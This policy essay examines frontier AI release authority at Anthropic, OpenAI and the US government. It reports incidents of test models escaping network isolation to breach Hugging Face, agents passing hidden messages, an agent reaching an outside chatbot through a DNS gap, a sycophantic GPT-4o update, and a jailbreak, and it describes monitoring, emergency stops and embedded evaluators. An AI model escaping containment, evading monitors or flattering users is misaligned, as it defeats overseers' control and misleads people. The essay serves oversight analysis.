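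The group's main protection is that OpenAI documents its reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. If Altman overruled the group, employees could probably find out, but outsiders might not. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation.

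The framework also did not name the group's members. In April 2025, a spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs it, and Altman has not been a member since 2024. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI (2025) also says the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points to a further safeguard from OpenAI's restructuring, in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware required directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, in safety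 and security decisions. However, releases don't need the committee's approval in advance, so the committee has to notice a bad decision and then act against the chief executive.

The government has sometimes had a say as well. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer.

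OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the company's November account of its procedures, the advisory group and the board committee have much the same roles as before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An earlier episode shows how OpenAI handled an objection that nobody could quantify. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains what happened.

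The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had no score to compare with their impression. It launched the update anyway and later described this as the wrong call.

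By Sunday, April 27, two days after the update reached everyone, staff could see that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The trial before launch had much the same flaw, because it measured whether people liked the new model, and they did, at least at first. Only the testers were likely to catch the problem.

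OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even when the scores looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even minor updates.

These changes are sensible, but OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, and it didn't identify who would give the new approval. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published ten days before the update, probably didn't help because flattery isn't among the three kinds of capability it covers. In a federal authorization package, the testers' unease would have stayed in the assessment report, and a named official would have had to accept it in writing. The official might well have done so, given the scores, but OpenAI would at least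 have had to decide beforehand who would weigh the scores against the testers' doubts.

### The pauses of 2026

The failures of 2026 were more serious, and most of them happened before any release decision. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages on an internal server for software packages and used the same server to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

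On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the newest model it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

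Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by finishing its own document. The company had said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In mid-August, with Astra already close to the threshold, it was still working on the update. An Astra model has since become OpenAI's strongest public model. The safeguards may be good, but the people who needed them to proceed also decided what would be enough.

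A second pause began on September 20. An agent working on a training task that involved web searches found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but that stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and added two independent layers of blocking.

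Stopping for 11 days was a fairly strong reaction, since the agent had done nothing very harmful and the stop must have been expensive. OPM's director left unauthorized systems running because the whole agency depended on them. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI depends on a training run, so it is much easier to stop than a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### From research to staff use to release

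OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out three stages for a model. In the research stage, staff train and test it in isolation. Employees then use it for their ordinary work, and finally it goes to customers. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

The safeguards differ by stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to keep it from doing harm, so it relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break out to test the barriers.

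Staff use is a big step because employees' models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. It installs the same filters against hacking and weapons work that the public version will have. It also monitors all the model's activity, especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company. Before a public release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

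OpenAI is also beginning to write safety cases for training. Its September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A reviewer in 2026 may therefore be reading something well short of a safety case.

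It is less clear who signs at each stage. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" suggests that some models reach staff without the group's involvement.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an emergency stop the company has built for research jobs, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. Revoking a federal authorization, by contrast, only withdraws permission. Somebody still has to switch the system off, and at OPM nobody did, even when the authorizations had lapsed. OpenAI's emergency stop leaves open who may switch the model on again, and on what evidence. It also doesn't help much if people are slow to use it. If most of the two and a half hours in September went on deciding what to do, a 35-second stop would have saved very little time. OpenAI has partly dealt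 with this by having its systems stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

### The four embedded assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, much as Anthropic had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations:

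- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone would notice.
- METR, which already has staff at Anthropic, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
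- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar problems.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, though it can request one for the evidence behind a finding. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

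Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. It covers computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce, which is a better arrangement than Microsoft had with the assessors it hired for GCC High. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish anything about it. This exclusion matters because the public can test released models to some extent but can't test internal ones at all.

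However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full, unredacted report. The committee is independent of Altman, and the board can reverse his decisions, so the evidence will reach people who could act on it.

Critics mostly complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce agrees with the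 critics about the label, and wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the program and still point out that it falls short of the promise, which seems right. He also suspects that Goodfire's part is closer to contract work than to an independent assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The pilots are only starting, and Transluce's staff were due to begin in early December, so their findings could affect later decisions but not the ones OpenAI made in the fall.

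### Why staff use needs its own signature

When approval is tied to public release, nobody has to sign for a model that a company considers too dangerous to sell but lets its own researchers use, so the most dangerous models get the least review. Deliberate misuse is less likely because employees are more trustworthy than the public, but the model itself may still do harm, and it has access to systems that no customer's copy could reach. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

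The people who could suffer also don't all work there. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests.

A decent argument against a strict gate is that a company finds problems through staff use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes giving a few employees a model trained for very long tasks. They ran into new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused their access and built new tests from what it had learned. If OpenAI had waited for perfect evidence before letting anyone use the model, it might not have found those failures until much later.

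But that experience fits a short-term, conditional authorization quite well. A named person could let 50 employees use a model for a month, without access to the code that trains its successors, and say in writing which misbehavior would end the trial. In 2025, OpenAI's framework already covered some agents that only employees would use, and it required safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking. The safety review announced in November is broader. OpenAI could still add the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk and a date on which that person has to decide again.

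Whoever signs for staff use of a model would have much the same conflict of interest as at release, and perhaps a worse one, because the company's own researchers want the best model for their work as soon as possible. A signature for staff use also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because that model was still in testing. For such cases, someone has to decide before a training run or a dangerous test begins, when there is even less evidence to base the decision on.

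## The US government's review of frontier models before release in 2026

Everyone who approves a release at Anthropic or OpenAI works for the company that made the model. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. It kept two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days and had OpenAI delay the public launch of one of its models. It did this without a law written for the purpose.

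Federal testing of frontier models was already fairly routine by then. NIST, which houses the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their major new models before and after release. In May the department also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

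### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was very good at hacking. The part about releasing models takes up about a page of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Officials had 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that scores above a set threshold on the benchmarks counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft called for 90 days of access,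 according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between then and a public launch. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model could be very useful to someone making a biological weapon and still not be covered.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the "determination" after consulting several other officials. This could mean only that the director sets the threshold, or also that the director decides which models exceed it. The second reading is more common and probably describes what happens in practice.

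When the 30 days end, the order doesn't require the government to write up its findings, recommend for or against release, or accept the remaining risk. In terms of NIST's seven steps, the NSA director categorizes the model and government testers can assess it, but nobody authorizes it. This was presumably deliberate, because an official who can accept the risk of a release can also refuse, and a power to refuse would be a licensing requirement, which the order expressly does not authorize.

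The administration argued for voluntary review in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It said that American companies lead the world in AI and that the government should be their partner instead of burdening them with unnecessary rules. Early access is also meant to let banks, hospitals and utilities use a model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get it.

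There was also a legal reason to keep the review voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme without a statute behind it, and the order doesn't invoke one. The Congressional Research Service thought voluntary review might help agencies catch dangerous capabilities earlier, but would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, officials drew the threshold too narrowly, or 30 days was too short.

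Two standard clauses at the end of the order turned out to matter. One preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls on a model. Under the other, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the sentence about licensing.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

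At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

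Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He did not explain what about the models had prompted the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

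The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the problem was how the company had responded to the issues. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

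Anthropic got the models back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The version with fewer safeguards returned first, but it went to a short list of known defenders, who are easier to supervise than the public.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US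 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

These letters are the closest the government has come to an authorization to operate for a frontier model. A senior official signed them, attached conditions, and could revoke the permission. But in the published accounts, Lutnick neither describes the remaining risk nor accepts it. Spencer Fane also found no criteria in the June 30 letter for reimposing the controls, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

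### Who assessed the risk

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. He said the June 12 decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said this kind of letter did not require such a review.

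So there was a separate assessor, at least formally. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own assessor thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently led to the shutdown. CAISI could still have advised caution on June 12, before it had properly examined the Amazon report. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick followed his assessor, overruled it, or acted before it had finished.

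CAISI was also in a weak position that month. In the week Fable 5 came out, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported on a White House directive curbing the unit.

It also isn't clear that Lutnick had the legal power to send the letter. Commerce fairly often sends companies private "is informed" letters, which tell them that a particular export needs a license, and many of these concern chip technology going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The rule he cited is about military intelligence users from specified countries, but he restricted every foreign national.

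Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raised a more basic doubt about whether using the model counts as an export at all. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could answer that foreign developers copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on huge numbers of its replies. But export law has generally not counted the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the controls. Lutnick withdrew them a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

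### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI received no such letter. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for the limited release. Altman had planned an open launch and began his announcement with "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

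Twelve days is not a long delay, and a staged release is a sensible way to introduce a model that is good at hacking. But the public knows of the clearance only from a news report. No official published the decision, gave reasons for it, or said who made it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

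Within two weeks, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved one of the GPT-5.6 models. An incident like that could have led the official who signed a federal authorization to review it. Officials may have had good grounds for leaving GPT-5.6 on the market, since the public version had safeguards that models lack during the kind of test that led to the break-in. But nobody had publicly signed the clearance, so no particular official had to say whether it still stood.

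### The August framework and the September accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff went over the document on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Only participating companies get the details. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could.

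Under one provision that did become public, the framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This makes review before release more important for open models than for others, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But a voluntary review does little about a Chinese developer with no wish to please the US government.

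The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. The case for hiding who makes the decisions and how a company can contest them seems much weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggested keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

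The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and it doesn't appear to have been published since. Stronger models have been released in that time, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. The order doesn't require officials to announce which models they designate, so there is no public list showing whether either was covered.

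On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks:

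- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The accord adds no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI are a start on the third layer. The fourth layer would strengthen oversight at any company whose board has so far left safety to management.

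These promises are useful, and a federal agency would recognize most of them. However, the six executives agreed to a set of practices and did not approve any particular model. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for companies to fix the problems auditors find, but does not call for them to delay a release until they have done so. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, although its framework leaves release decisions to Altman or someone he designates.

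### Set beside an authorization to operate

| | Published criteria | Written decision | Named signer | Separate assessor | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ATO | NIST's controls, but no fixed limit on risk | Yes | The authorizing official | Yes | Rare, though Congress has required appeals against delays in the military |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | No, the benchmarks are classified | Not required | The NSA director, for the designation only | Not required | None in the order |
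| June 12 export controls | No | Yes, sent privately | Lutnick | CAISI, by Kessler's account | Anthropic could apply for a license |
| June 26 and June 30 letters | No | Yes, sent privately | Lutnick | CAISI, by Anthropic's account | No process in the June 30 letter |
| GPT-5.6 preview and clearance | No | None made public | None made public | None made public | None made public |
| September accord | General practices | None on any model | Six executives, for the practices | An outside auditor | None |

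The ordinary ATO process also offers poor means of appeal, but this matters less inside the government, where the system owner and the authorizing official usually work for the same agency and can take a disagreement to the same boss. Anthropic needed an appeal far more than a benefits office does. It is a private company with hundreds of millions of users, and the official who stopped its product answers to a president whose administration was already fighting the company over a Pentagon contract.

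A new federal system also stays off until an official signs, whereas under the June order a developer can release a frontier model unless it agrees to wait or an official finds another power to stop it. The June 12 signature therefore came three days after the launch, when withdrawing the model would disrupt everyone who had started using it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

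### Voluntary in name

Critics on the left and the right concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI could hardly treat a request to delay GPT-5.6 as optional. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the result might be worse than an "FDA for AI". He dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but the agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, and its process is more predictable for companies. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over an unpublished standard.

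Kessler came close to confirming their point. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That is a mild threat, and it is hard to reconcile with a voluntary program.

The June shutdown is weaker evidence than Londoño suggests that the government punishes companies for staying out. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and Anthropic says it had worked with the government and others for weeks before the launch to attack Fable 5's safeguards. If so, it lost its model despite cooperating. This may worry developers more, because Anthropic had no obvious rule it could have followed to avoid the shutdown.

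The government could have acted first and explained itself soon afterwards, to a court or at least to Congress. That would have allowed for emergencies, which a defender of the administration could fairly say don't leave time for hearings. If the Amazon report had revealed a way to unlock all of the model's hacking skills, a month of legal process beforehand would have been far too slow. Anthropic did get its models back in less than three weeks, through talks with the same officials who had taken them away.

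The critics disagree about whether the government should have such a power. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to unchecked, secret control. It imagines an administration choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and excluding the Democratic National Committee. This scenario is speculative, but nothing published would prevent it. Cato opposes approval before release in general and prefers industry-led rules with narrow limits set by Congress. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), published in October, is more favorable toward a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies, apparently the September accord or a companion to it. It calls the commitment "in many ways a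 positive step" that left questions unanswered.

### An outside assessor on the FedRAMP pattern

Most of the critics want Congress to act, but one proposal would mostly work within the existing order. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an article by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

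Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as assessors. These centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do technical work for the government under long-term agreements and already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. After consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

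The proposal improves on FedRAMP in an important way, because the research centers' agreements restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on AI developers for money. The assessors of GCC High depended on Microsoft. But the centers do depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which would appoint them, includes the NSA. They would probably be better at resisting a developer than at telling the NSA it was wrong.

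Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under government contracts. Thirty days is still tight. MITRE's final report on HealthCare.gov came only after the site had opened.

Even if the plan worked well, it would mainly improve the designation and the choice of partners. An assessor could show that a model is as good at hacking as the NSA director believes, but the order would still not assign any official to decide whether to accept the risk of releasing it.

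### The bills in Congress

Several bills would produce more evidence about frontier models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would make developers evaluate certain models before deployment. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Audits and reports would have helped in June, when the argument was largely about what one jailbreak could do, but they don't determine who has the authority to stop a release.

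The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, and to require disclosure and court review whichever legal authority the president uses. It would also consider letting Congress override the restriction. It describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators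 to have a license.

A judge would therefore make the final decision, and the government would have to bring the evidence. This is nearly the reverse of an authorization to operate. It would have protected Anthropic well in June, because a court would hardly have inferred imminent catastrophe from a demonstration that weaker models could also reproduce. But it would also protect a developer whose model was probably dangerous in a way that nobody could yet prove, which is the usual situation before a release. Leaving evaluators unlicensed would give the court less assurance that the people who tested the model were competent or independent, whereas FedRAMP accredits its assessors and can remove them.

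Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected to its effect on state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Most of those who pressed Kessler about the private letters were Democrats, and Democrats swept the November midterm elections, so the next Congress will probably hold the hearings that the Center for American Progress asked for. Any bill that limits the president's power over releases would still need his signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

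## How a named release authority for frontier models could be built

The June executive order does not assign anyone in government to accept the risk of releasing a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI do assign that decision, but they lack many of the roles and documents that support it in a federal agency. The table lists the main ones beside their nearest equivalents and marks the gaps.

| In a federal authorization | At an AI developer | At a government reviewer |
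|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates | Gap: the NSA director only designates the models that the review covers |
| System owner | Research and product teams. Gap: they answer to the same chief executive who signs | The developer, which chooses whether to submit a model |
| Assessor | The company's own testers, plus embedded evaluators such as METR. Gap: the signer need not wait for the outsiders | CAISI. Gap: no duty to publish its findings |
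| Authorization package | Anthropic's Risk Report; OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Gap: no required written findings |
| NIST's catalog of controls | The company's own safety framework. Gap: the company can rewrite it | Classified hacking benchmarks. Gap: nothing on other dangers |
| End date | Gap: approvals don't expire | Gap: clearances don't expire |
| Agency head, who can overrule the official | The board or its safety committee | The president. Gap: the developer has no set way to appeal |
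| Inspector general | Gap: embedded evaluators do some of this work, by invitation | The departments' inspectors general, and GAO |

A developer could close some of these gaps by itself. It could put an end date on each approval, or promise not to sign until the outside evaluators have reported. But it can't easily make its signer independent of the business, and it can't write a catalog of safeguards that its competitors also have to follow. Those changes would probably require a regulator or a law. They are hardly worth making unless putting one person's name on a decision changes what that person decides. The best evidence on that comes from auditing and banking.

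### Audit partners and bank executives

Since 2009 the partner who leads the audit of a British company has had to sign the audit report personally. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the rule, and then with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

Audit quality can't be observed directly, so the study used indirect signs. One was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on accounting estimates and that a statistical model can't explain. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers are adjusting the figures. After the rule, abnormal accruals fell, companies were less likely to hit an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose significantly. The comparison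 with foreign companies generally supported the idea that British audits had improved.

The American rule was weaker. Since January 31, 2017, an audit firm has had to name the partner on a form filed with the regulator within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's public filings. The report itself is still signed only in the firm's name. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared audits from the rule's first five months with audits of the same companies a year earlier and found that several measures of quality had improved.

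That improvement could have had other causes, so the study added control groups. One was large companies that had already been identifying their audit partners at shareholder meetings. Another was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures showed no statistically significant effect, and an effect larger than a third of a standard deviation was unlikely for any of those eight. The ninth showed that companies recognized bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose about 4 percent relative to the companies that had already identified their partners, but did not rise significantly relative to the other control group.

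*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) examined the same first year and did find a significant improvement in audit quality. However, it compared that year with the one before, and gains from this kind of comparison mostly disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues added control groups. The Burke result is therefore probably the less reliable of the two.

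The American and British results are harder to reconcile. Perhaps signing an opinion affects partners psychologically in a way that being named on a form does not. Or perhaps American partners already had inspectors and private lawsuits to fear, so the rule could add little to their caution. The Netherlands is a useful test because Dutch partners, like British ones, had to start signing personally. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality there, using Britain before its own rule as one comparison. That is evidence against the act of signing being the main cause of the British improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from the financial crisis, which gave auditors plenty of other reasons to be careful, although the comparison with matched foreign companies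 should have removed part of that effect.

Newer research has not settled the matter, and some of it examines whether investors use the names at all. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when firms filed the forms.

Britain's rules for senior bankers are closer to what an AI developer would need, because they cover the executives who run a business. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued that no one is accountable unless a specific individual is. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities, and must take "reasonable steps" to keep their part of the business under control.

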